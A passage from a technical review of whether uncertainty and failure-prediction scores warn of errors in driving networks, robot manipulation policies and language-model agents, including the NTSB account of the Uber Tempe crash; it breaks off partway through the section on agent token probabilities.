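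The separate figures for precision and recall are more informative. These are percentages, averaged over the three warning times:

| Monitor | Severe weather (precision / recall) | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Overall F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 | 98 / 93 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 | 91 / 89 | 100 / 92 | 90 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22 / 96 | 26 / 83 | 63 / 95 | 76 |
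| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 | 44 / 84 | 65 / 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 | 12 / 75 | 43 / 95 | 66 |

Grewal and colleagues used two older monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye, for comparison. SelfOracle measures how badly a separate network reconstructs the camera image, so it detects unfamiliar scenes without information from the steering network. In severe weather it did better than the five-network ensemble, with an F3 of 92 against 87. SelfOracle was much worse at catching failures by faulty steering networks, presumably because the sunny images looked normal. ThirdEye computes its score from maps of the image regions that most influence the steering network.

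Dropout's recall was close to the ensembles', so nearly all of its disadvantage came from false alarms. Extra passes did not improve its F3, which was 76 with 32 passes and 74 with 128.

Warnings were also less reliable further in advance. In milder weather, the five-network ensemble predicted every failure one second ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead, which is the notice the car needs.

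The figures would probably be lower in practice. Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings from dozens of candidates, and the best threshold level for each method, using the same failures on which they report results. The runs also average nearly four failures each, and precision falls when failures are rarer.

The tests also involved very simple driving, at a constant 30 mph on an empty track. The car never had to decide whether to brake, yield or overtake, and it could fail only by leaving the track. Snow or darkness changes the whole image, but a pedestrian stepping off a kerb changes only a small part of it, and these tests don't show that the networks would disagree about the pedestrian. Grewal and colleagues expect that urban driving would require changes to the method. Their monitor never took control of the car, so it is unknown how many of the failures a three-second warning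 would have prevented.

### Weaker results with the same methods

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles and dropout on simulated runs from the same earlier project and got far lower figures. Their ensemble of ten networks caught 26% of the failures in bad weather and 22% of those by faulty networks. Dropout caught 17% of the bad-weather failures and 46% of those by faulty networks.

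Part of the gap probably comes from the threshold, which was set 10% above the highest score from a sample of normal driving. A threshold this high reduces false alarms but misses more failures. But it can't explain the result for faulty networks, where the ensemble's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

A more likely explanation is that the ensembles were made up differently. When Ayerdi and colleagues tested a type of training fault, they gave all ten networks that fault, and networks with the same flaw may well agree on the same wrong steering angle. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake, and they appear to have used these to score recordings of drives by the faulty networks. Sound networks might disagree simply because a badly driven car ends up in unusual positions on the road. If so, the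 high recall for faulty networks in the table above is weak evidence that uncertainty would reveal a hidden fault in a car's own network, since every copy of that network would have learned from the same flawed data.

Ayerdi and colleagues also tested a small physical rover on two indoor tracks, changing its surroundings until it drove off course. On each track, the ensemble raised an alarm in one of the nine recordings of these failures, and dropout raised none. On one track, nearly every normal lap had a higher dropout score than the laps that failed. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that a better threshold would have made the dropout monitor effective.

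Their own method did better with only one extra pass of the network. It mirrors the camera image, runs the network again, and checks whether the steering angle is also mirrored. If the network steers 5 degrees left on the original image, it should steer 5 degrees right on the mirrored one. The uncertainty score is the difference from that expected angle. The check caught 44% of the failures caused by changed surroundings on one track and 56% on the other, and it caught all the failures caused by faulty networks. Faulty networks were easier to catch partly because the rover took 20 to 40 seconds on average to leave the track with them, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the other failures.

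### The same car in simulation and on a physical track

A monitor tuned in a simulator may also behave differently on a real vehicle even when nothing goes wrong. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car with a simulated copy on an identical 11-metre track. They trained three network designs separately on simulated and real images, and each of the six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

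The steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but dropout uncertainty was higher on the physical car for all three designs. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for a design called Chauffeur and large for one called Epoch. Stocco and colleagues suggest that changing light, image noise and mechanical delays may be responsible. The physical car also used only 16 dropout passes per image, compared with 64 in the simulator, which makes each score noisier.

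All of these laps succeeded, so the extra uncertainty did not signal a failure. An alarm threshold set in the simulator would have produced more false alarms on the physical car, especially with Epoch.

The simulated scores were still useful for predicting which conditions would make the physical car fail. Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images, for example by adding blur or fog, and found 86 test conditions in which the simulated car completed its lap. The physical car left the track in 25 of them. It failed in 21 of the 42 conditions with above-median simulated uncertainty, but in only 4 of the other 44. Physically testing only the more uncertain half would have found 84% of the failures. That is good enough for deciding what to test first, but if uncertainty were used as an alarm, half of its warnings would be false.

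### Planners that handle traffic

More recent driving networks plan a path through traffic, which makes failure harder to define. VAD, for example, takes images from several cameras and outputs six positions for the car over the next three seconds. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) examined monitors for VAD using nuScenes, a collection of recorded human drives. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. By that definition, VAD failed on 31% of 5,119 test images.

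The first scores tested were novelty scores, which measure how unlike the training data a scene is, based on the network's internal features. The AUROC was 0.500 for features of the front camera images and 0.526 for features of the overhead view that VAD builds from its cameras. Both are about as good as guessing. In the lane-keeping tests, unfamiliar weather caused many of the failures, so a measure of unfamiliarity could predict them. VAD's errors on nuScenes mostly don't seem to come from unfamiliar scenes, at least as these features represent them.

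Monitors trained on labelled failures did much better. A small network that used VAD's internal planning features predicted which plans would be more than 2 metres from the human path with an AUROC of 0.868. Another that used only the vehicle's current motion, the navigation command (such as "turn left") and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal features to the second monitor did not improve it. Both monitors were trained to recognise failures directly, so neither measures uncertainty.

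Advani and colleagues warn that the 0.924 may be partly circular. The planned path is both one of the monitor's inputs and one of the two paths that define a failure. If VAD misjudges the car's future speed by 10% at 15 metres per second, the plan is off by an average of 2.6 metres over the six positions, which counts as a failure. At 1 metre per second, the same relative error is less than 20 centimetres. A monitor could therefore predict many "failures" from the car's speed alone. Timing and speed do account for much of the disagreement. After three seconds, 79% of plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human, while 32% were more than a metre to one side.

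To avoid this problem, Advani and colleagues repeated the test with failures that depend on information the monitor doesn't have, namely the true positions of other road users and the edges of the road.

| Monitor's inputs | Over 2 m from the human's path | Within 1 m of another road user | Touches the road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal planning features | 0.868 | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| Vehicle motion, command and planned path | 0.924 | 0.703 | 0.818 |

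The second monitor is still at least about as good as the first, so circularity doesn't explain its whole advantage. But both are much worse at predicting a close pass to a vehicle or pedestrian, which is the most important failure for a safety monitor to catch.

Turns distorted the results in a different way. When failure meant a plan heading more than 10 degrees away from the human's direction, the navigation command alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance because they had mostly learned to recognise turns.

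All of these tests are open-loop, so researchers compare the plan with a recording and the car never follows it. A large distance from the human's path may not be dangerous. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) tested a different planner, VaVAM, in a simulator where the car did follow its plans. The plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (median 1.2 metres) than in completed runs (median 2.0 metres). Even a monitor that perfectly predicted distance from the human path could therefore have rated the completed runs as riskier than the runs that ended in a collision.

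Novelty predicted failures better for LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. Advani and colleagues counted a map as a failure if its lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The best novelty score had an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.780 for a trained monitor of internal features and 0.825 for a trained monitor that used only the finished map. So the weak novelty result for VAD does not hold for every driving network, although the output was again the best predictor of failure.

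### Output uncertainty in newer systems

Few of these results concern the uncertainty of the planner's own output. Dropout is harder to apply to a large planner than to a small steering network, and where it is applied limits what it can detect. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes applying dropout only to the planning stage of UniAD, another planner that learns perception and planning together. Perception is then the same on every pass, so if it misses a pedestrian, all the sampled plans start from the same mistaken scene and may agree perfectly.

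The same work includes a baseline that predicts collisions using a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. On UniAD, its AUROC was about 0.76, but its average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, was only 17%. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if a method is fairly good at ranking failures above safe cases.

Current planners do make perception errors of this kind. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) analyses a camera-only planner that drives short simulated scenes. Most of the planner's worst results came from paths that crossed the edge of the road by a few tens of centimetres, in places where its own map still showed road. Checking the path against that map fixed only a minority of these cases, because the map contained the same error. The paper doesn't report how uncertain the planner was. A monitor would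 need an independent source of information to catch such errors reliably.

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that samples many possible paths in the CARLA simulator and uses their spread to measure uncertainty. A simple rule that made the car act on this uncertainty raised its driving score slightly, by 1.7%. This test is more demanding than comparing uncertainty scores with recorded failures, because false alarms and badly timed reactions can lower the driving score. However, the result covers only one planner and one rule.

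Driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together, could in principle use token probabilities as a warning signal. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested general-purpose and specialised models on clean and corrupted images. Accuracy and the reliability of the models' confidence did not always change together, and no model did consistently well on accuracy, calibration and AUROC. A model's confidence may therefore become less reliable even when its accuracy doesn't fall, and a more accurate model may not be better at detecting its own errors.

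Vision-language models are poor safety monitors without further calibration. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), one model flagged only 4.6% of the planned paths that led to a collision, and another flagged 39.1%.

Some researchers look for inconsistency instead of uncertainty. Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model for driving, writes a short explanation of its decision before it outputs a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses 150 pairs of explanations and paths to test monitors that check whether the two match. If the model wrote that it would stop for a pedestrian but planned a path that continued, such a monitor would flag the mismatch, whatever the token probabilities. It would miss a mistake that the explanation and the path share, because the two would still match.

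### Unstable classifications before the Tempe crash

Even a clear sign of uncertainty is useless if the rest of the software discards it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

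The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
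| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Repeated changes of classification are a kind of disagreement over time, and a monitor could have counted them. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and previous positions, but ignored those positions whenever the class changed. It also treated every "other" object as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but each new label erased the evidence of her movement. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software treated any vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane as travelling along that lane. The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

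The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. That was too late to stop, because the software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it only gradually. Under those limits, a car at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop. At 2.7 seconds before impact, the label had already changed several times and the car was still about 52 metres away. An alarm then could have stopped the car in time if it had led to immediate braking.

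When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If a collision was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and begin to slow gently. In the Tempe crash, the car did not warn the operator when the delay began, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

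The operator was the main safeguard, but she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, including its lack of measures to keep operators attentive. A monitor that hands control to a person relies on that person being ready, and none of the simulated tests above measured that readiness.

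The published timeline isn't enough to conclude that an uncertainty monitor would have prevented the crash. It contains labels but no probabilities, so it doesn't show how confident the software was in each one, or how often labels changed for harmless objects. If labels changed constantly in ordinary traffic, an alarm based on these changes would have caused the false braking that Uber was trying to avoid.

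The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber later made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. When Uber ran the revised software on the sensor data from the crash, it identified the pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes, so we can't tell from the simulation how much each change contributed.

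## Does uncertainty warn of failures in robot manipulation?

A robot arm's failures are harder to predict than those of a car on an empty track, because the arm can miss its grasp, drop an object or put it in the wrong place, and can often do the same task correctly in several ways. In most published tests, the spread of a policy's sampled movements gives a useful but imperfect warning of failure. The entropy of the policy's output tokens is less reliable, and for the vision-language-action model OpenVLA it is often no better than guessing.

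### Entropy and unfamiliar scenes

Römer and colleagues tested action-chunk entropy, which measures how scattered a policy's sampled movement sequences are, on five tasks, each with its own policy. In the three simulated tasks, a robot sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks or pushed a T-shaped object into position. In the two real-world tasks, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape and another pushed a chair under a table. The test runs included altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size or a rope that springs back after the robot lays it down, to make failures more common. The researchers set the thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, because causing failures on purpose can endanger a robot and its surroundings.

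The table shows the balanced accuracy of action-chunk entropy, two other scores, and FIPER, the full system, which combines entropy with image novelty:

| Task | Test runs | STAC | Image novelty | Action-chunk entropy | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T | 300 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
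| Folding a rope | 20 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, entropy alone caught 92% of the failures, but it also raised an alarm in 44% of the successful runs.

The image novelty score comes from random network distillation, which uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on data from successful runs. Nothing in its training makes it match the target on other data, so the gap between the two outputs tends to grow when a scene is unfamiliar:

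novelty = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖

Here x is the policy's internal encoding of the camera images, which filters out much of the visual detail that doesn't matter for the task.

Novelty and entropy raise false alarms for different reasons. A scene can be unfamiliar to a policy that still handles it well, and a policy can briefly have high entropy in a familiar scene because human demonstrators acted in varied ways. Suppose each score exceeds its threshold in 40% of successful runs and 95% of failed ones, independently of the other. An alarm that requires both would then sound in only 16% of successful runs, but still in about 90% of failed ones. In practice the two scores tend to rise together, so requiring both helps less. When Römer and colleagues required both, false alarms fell from 44% to 35% of successful runs, and recall stayed at 92%. When they let either score raise the alarm,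 with the same type of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs.

Requiring both scores delays the warning. On average, the alarm came 30% of the way through the maximum run length, compared with 25% for entropy alone. In the rope task, it came at 33% instead of 13%. The combined monitor also raises no alarm if the policy is uncertain in a familiar scene, or if it chooses a wrong movement with low uncertainty in an unfamiliar one.

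The evidence for combining the scores is weaker than the averages suggest. Four-fifths of the improvement comes from the chair task, where there were about four fewer false alarms in 20 test runs. In the three simulated tasks, which have far more runs, balanced accuracy barely changed. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the same tasks, so results would probably be worse on new ones.

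A false alarm rate of 35% would be a serious problem for a robot that rarely fails. If 20 out of 1,000 runs failed, the monitor would raise about 18 correct alarms and 343 false ones, so only 5% of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate should be lower when conditions stay close to the calibration runs, but Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their method's accuracy may be too low for work such as an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

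### Consistent plans and familiar observations

STAC, which compares the overlapping parts of consecutive plans, did worst where the robot had several good options, detecting only 9% of the failures in the sorting task. But it did better than entropy on the chair task, so neither score is best for every task.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with two arms. They also changed the conditions, for example by moving the camera 10 centimetres during the run or using a towel of a new colour. Their most consistent score, logpZO, is based on the robot's observations and not on the policy's actions. A model learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to end up unusually far from the centre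 of the noise distribution, and the score is its squared distance from that centre.

The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Any single score would average less, because the best one was chosen for each setting after the results were known. Still, these figures are close to what Römer and colleagues found for action-chunk entropy, so a monitor of single-task policies can do fairly well without measuring action uncertainty. In Römer and colleagues' own comparison, logpZO averaged 0.69 and entropy averaged 0.74.

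STAC had the best accuracy in 4 of Xu and colleagues' 16 simulated comparisons, but its alarms usually came too late, after an average successful run would have finished. STAC also needed 256 sampled plans per step, which took 1.45 seconds on a graphics card, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds.

Late alarms can make a score look better than it is. Römer and colleagues found that adding up a score over the whole run, as STAC does, detects failures mainly because failed runs last longer and accumulate higher totals. Such a score may detect a failure only after it has happened. A sliding window largely avoids this problem and raises far fewer false alarms than a threshold on each step.

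### Policies that perform many tasks

Vision-language-action models follow written instructions for many tasks, and engineers cannot collect calibration runs for all of them. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore tested failure detectors on tasks that were not used to fit them. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and also ran π0 on a second benchmark, SimplerEnv. In each LIBERO test, three of the ten tasks were left out when fitting the detector, although the models' developers had already fine-tuned the models on LIBERO.

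Their own detector, SAFE, is a small network that reads the model's internal activations and outputs a failure score. It learns from labelled successes and failures, so it is a trained failure detector and not an uncertainty measure. The table gives AUROCs, first for new tasks and then averaged over the available columns:

| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0 on SimplerEnv | Average, new tasks | Average, known tasks |
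|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, average | 0.50 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Token entropy, highest | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Variation between ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| STAC | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Random network distillation | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
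| SAFE (simpler version) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Token entropy predicted failures about as well as guessing. Across known and new tasks, it scored between 0.45 and 0.53 on OpenVLA and between 0.47 and 0.63 on π0-FAST. Variation between sampled actions was a clearly better predictor on both models.

Scores fitted to past runs lost the most accuracy on new tasks. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's activations are from those of earlier runs, relative to how much those runs vary. Its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.67, and that of random network distillation fell from 0.75 to 0.66. Both compare a new run with runs of other tasks, so a change of task can look like a failure. Variation between sampled actions, which needs no fitting, kept an accuracy of 0.71. SAFE lost only 0.03, probably because it had to use features that signalled failure in several tasks at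 once.

How SAFE compares with sampled variation depends on the model. SAFE was 17 points better on SimplerEnv and 8 points better on OpenVLA, but slightly worse on π0 in LIBERO. The simpler version of SAFE adds up its scores over the run, so it may benefit from failed runs being longer.

Gu and colleagues also measured the variation in separate parts of the sampled actions. For π0 on new LIBERO tasks, variation in the gripper's movement scored only 0.55, while variation in the command to open or close it scored 0.75. A monitor that tracks only the arm's movement could therefore miss a useful sign that the policy is uncertain whether to grasp.

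Drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. SAFE added less than a millisecond, but it needs failed runs for training. In a test of 13 tasks on a real arm, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task. Many riskier tasks would not allow that many deliberate failures.

### Why entropy succeeds in one study and fails in another

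Römer and colleagues found action-chunk entropy useful, while Gu and colleagues found token entropy almost useless. Policy size doesn't explain the difference, because action-chunk entropy also worked on a large model, π0.5. In Lee and Har's *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), its AUROC for detecting failures averaged 0.84 in 6,000 simulated runs with altered object positions, backgrounds or object appearances.

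The choice of metric doesn't explain the difference either. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. A single threshold gives one point on that curve. Two straight lines that join the point to the curve's two ends enclose an area of

(1 + recall − false alarm rate) / 2

which is the balanced accuracy. For Römer and colleagues' entropy score, this is (1 + 0.92 − 0.44) / 2, or 0.74. The full curve usually encloses a larger area, so the AUROC would probably be above 0.74 and the gap between the two studies would widen. In Lee and Har's tests, the same entropy score that had an AUROC of 0.84 had a balanced accuracy of only 0.71, because its threshold came from familiar conditions.

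The way of measuring uncertainty matters more. In Gu and colleagues' table, average token entropy has an AUROC of 0.50 for OpenVLA and 0.59 for π0-FAST, while sampled variation has 0.65 and 0.75 on the same tasks. Token entropy probably does worse because it ignores the distance between movements, so an even split between neighbouring bins gives the same entropy as one between opposite ends of the range. In π0-FAST, tokens encode a whole movement sequence in compressed form, so uncertainty about one token has no simple relation to uncertainty about where the arm will go. Action-chunk entropy avoids both problems because it divides physical space into cells.

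Sampling can measure uncertainty only if the policy chooses its actions with some randomness. Valle and colleagues repeated each inference four times and scored uncertainty by how much the actions differed. In half of their 12 combinations of model and task, the actions were always identical, so the score carried no information.

Testing many tasks together can also hide a useful signal. Suppose successful runs of one task have entropies between 1 and 2 bits and failed runs between 3 and 4. In a second task, with more varied demonstrations, successful runs have 5 to 6 bits and failed runs 7 to 8. Entropy perfectly separates successes from failures within each task. But if a test pools equal numbers of runs from both tasks, failures of the first task score below successes of the second, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. Römer and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each task its own policy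 and threshold.

Finally, token entropy means more for some models than for others. Valle and colleagues ran three vision-language-action models in 500 simulated scenes for each of four tasks, and had experts grade every successful run as high, medium or low quality. For the task of picking up an object, their figures convert to the following AUROCs for token entropy, where each column compares failed runs with successful runs of one grade:

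| Model | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality | All successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| π0 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| OpenVLA | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The last column weights each grade by its number of runs. OpenVLA's 0.42 is based on only 32 successes, but it agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that token entropy doesn't work for this model. The same formula gives good warning of failures for SpatialVLA. Results also varied by task. When SpatialVLA had to move one object near another, token entropy separated failures from high-quality successes with an AUROC of only 0.65.

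Runs in the low-quality column reached their goal only after repeated drops, collisions or failed grasps. SpatialVLA was about as uncertain in these runs as in failed ones, so an alarm during such a run could be useful for safety even though a test of task success would count it as false.

Valle and colleagues also found that some failing robots looked certain because they had stopped moving. If the policy cannot find its target, the arm may stay still, and uncertainty scores based on changes in the command fall to almost zero. A separate check for lack of movement would catch these cases.

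### Isolating the epistemic part

Because entropy also reflects harmless variety in the demonstrations, several researchers have tried to measure epistemic uncertainty separately.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use a small ensemble. Their method applies to flow-matching policies. The monitor starts two separately trained policies from the same random noise and measures how much the directions they follow towards a finished movement differ. If u₁ and u₂ are the directions and s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), then under certain mathematical conditions

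D = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

where E is the average over the points that the first policy passes through. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The factor s/(1 − s) gives more weight to differences near the end, when the movement is almost settled. It is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9.

If both policies learned that an arm can pass to the left or right of a box, their directions agree and D stays low, even though each policy's entropy is high. If the scene is unfamiliar, the policies may have learned different responses, which raises D. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues report that this score was 8 percentage points more accurate overall than existing methods at detecting failures. However, engineers must train and run at least two large policies.

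Lee and Har avoid the second policy by making small random changes to the weights of the first. Their monitor compares the original model's planned movements with those of four altered copies, and starts all five from the same noise so that only the weights differ. If the training data strongly determine what to do in a scene, small changes to the weights should make little difference. They compared this perturbation score with other methods on π0.5:

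| Score | Average AUROC, 12 simulated test sets | AUROC, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Variation between sampled actions | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Random network distillation | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Perturbation beat sampled variation on all 12 simulated sets, which supports the idea that changing the model provides information that repeated sampling from it doesn't. Its advantage over action-chunk entropy is less clear. Each was better on six sets, and perturbation's average lead falls from 0.023 to about 0.006 if one set, in which objects had moved, is excluded. Entropy scored 0.43 on that set, which means that failed runs tended to have lower entropy than successful ones.

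On the real robot, a policy trained to pick up a green cup had to pick up a black one. Random network distillation was best at warning of failures, perhaps because unfamiliarity is a better sign of failure when a robot has only one task. The test had 50 runs, 20 of them failures, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

Perturbation strength also needs careful tuning. On the real robot, AUROC fell from 0.75 at the best strength to 0.40 at three times that strength. Lee and Har chose the strength using 20 successful and 10 failed runs of the green-cup task, so their method needed some failures even though it needs no training. The best strength in simulation was six times the best on the real robot.

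Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, need neither a second policy nor altered copies. They store the policy's internal encodings of its training demonstrations and measure how well these cover a new observation. With a single stored demonstration at distance d, and a small correction left out, their score simplifies to

u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

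where ℓ sets how quickly familiarity fades. The score is 0 at the demonstration, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. With many demonstrations, the full formula also accounts for overlap between them, so ten near-identical examples don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

In simulated tests with a model called SmolVLA, this score performed about as well as disagreement between two policies and was up to 50 times faster to compute. Separate scores for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's position can also indicate which input is unfamiliar, which would help a person decide how to respond to an alarm. However, the score is based only on whether the policy has seen similar inputs, not on the actions it chooses, and Keller and colleagues point out that unfamiliarity does not imply failure.

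### Hard tasks and risky moments

A score can predict failures across a set of tasks without detecting when a particular run is going wrong. Keller and colleagues found that scores do well on the usual LIBERO tests mainly by identifying which tasks the training data cover poorly. Suppose a policy fails 80% of the time on one task and 10% on another, with equal numbers of runs. A score that gave every run of the first task the same higher value would have an AUROC of about 0.85, but it would give no reason to stop one run of a task and let another continue. Within a task, much of the difference between success and failure in these tests comes from chance, and Keller and colleagues could only weakly assess how well scores rank runs of the same task.

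To get around this, they altered the camera images, instructions or robot positions within each task, and passed the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy. Under these conditions, their uncertainty scores worked at least as well as disagreement between two policies for choosing which situations to pass on.

Identifying the moment of danger is harder than recognising a bad run. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a monitor that learns without examples of failure. On 600 runs by vision-language-action models, its AUROC was 0.91 for whole runs, each judged by its highest score, but 0.79 for individual moments. Most of the AUROCs above are for whole runs, so they probably overstate how well a monitor would choose when to interrupt.

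Many alarms also come after the mistake. In Gu and colleagues' examples from a real robot, SAFE raised one alarm after the policy had frozen and another after the object had slipped out of the gripper. When Lee and Har's perturbation score detected a failure in simulation, the alarm came on average 56% of the way through the run. An alarm that late may leave time to retry a grasp, but not to catch a glass the robot has already knocked over.

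*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a distance between internal features with the consistency of consecutive plans, much as FIPER combines novelty with entropy. It requires no failure data, and it needs no extra samples because it uses only plans that the policy has already produced. This makes it faster and so easier to run at every step.

None of these scores measures whether the robot is doing what the person asked. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) examines 95 runs in which a robot carried out an action that its instruction had forbidden. Entropy flagged only 21% of them. A policy's entropy can be just as low when it misses the word "not" as when it interprets the instruction correctly. A detector that read the model's internal goal flagged all 95 runs, but so would a simple rule that looked for "not" in the instruction. The detector also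 flagged 25 runs in which the robot had only stalled.

It is also unclear how many failures an alarm would prevent. Lee and Har, for example, computed their real-robot scores from recorded data, so no alarm changed what the robot did. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a monitor together with the intervention it triggers. Stopping an arm that is holding a towel above a table is harmless, but stopping one halfway through pouring hot water could cause a spill.

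## Does uncertainty warn of failed runs by language model agents?

The scores that a monitor can compute before a language model agent acts have mostly predicted failed runs poorly, and some tend to rate failed runs as less risky than successful ones. The agent's own judgement of its finished work and the agreement between several complete runs are better predictors, but they are usually available only after the agent has taken actions such as sending messages or making bookings.

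### Token probabilities

The main evidence comes from Bouchard and Chauhan, who ran five models (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) on four sets of multi-turn tasks. One set has 200 tasks that require the right function calls. The other three are customer-service tasks for a shop (114 tasks), an airline (50) and a telecoms company (114), in which another language model plays the customer. None of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, and their success rates ranged from 5% to 80%.

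Each run is labeled a success or a failure. An airline run succeeds only if it leaves the database in exactly the correct state. A run that books nothing and a run that cancels the wrong flight therefore get the same label, so the results don't show whether any score distinguishes harmful failures from other failures.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested three token-probability formulas with four ways of combining turns, which gives 240 results across the 20 pairs of model and task set. The AUROC was below 0.5 in 91 results, and the whole 95% interval was below 0.5 in 21. Random scores would produce about six such intervals, so at least some of these scores tend to rate failed runs as less uncertain than successful ones. Fifteen of the 21 intervals came from the telecoms tasks.

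Changing how a score was combined across turns could reverse its ranking of failed and successful runs. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, the probability of the action's text had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns, but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone.

A live monitor that used a score with an AUROC of 0.23 would be worse than one that raised alarms at random. Suppose 20 of 100 runs are going to fail, and the monitor stops the 20 runs with the highest alarm scores. Stopping 20 runs at random would catch about 4 failures and leave about 16 among the other 80 runs, or 20%. The monitor might catch only one failure, which would mean stopping 19 good runs and leaving 19 failures among the other 80, or 24%.

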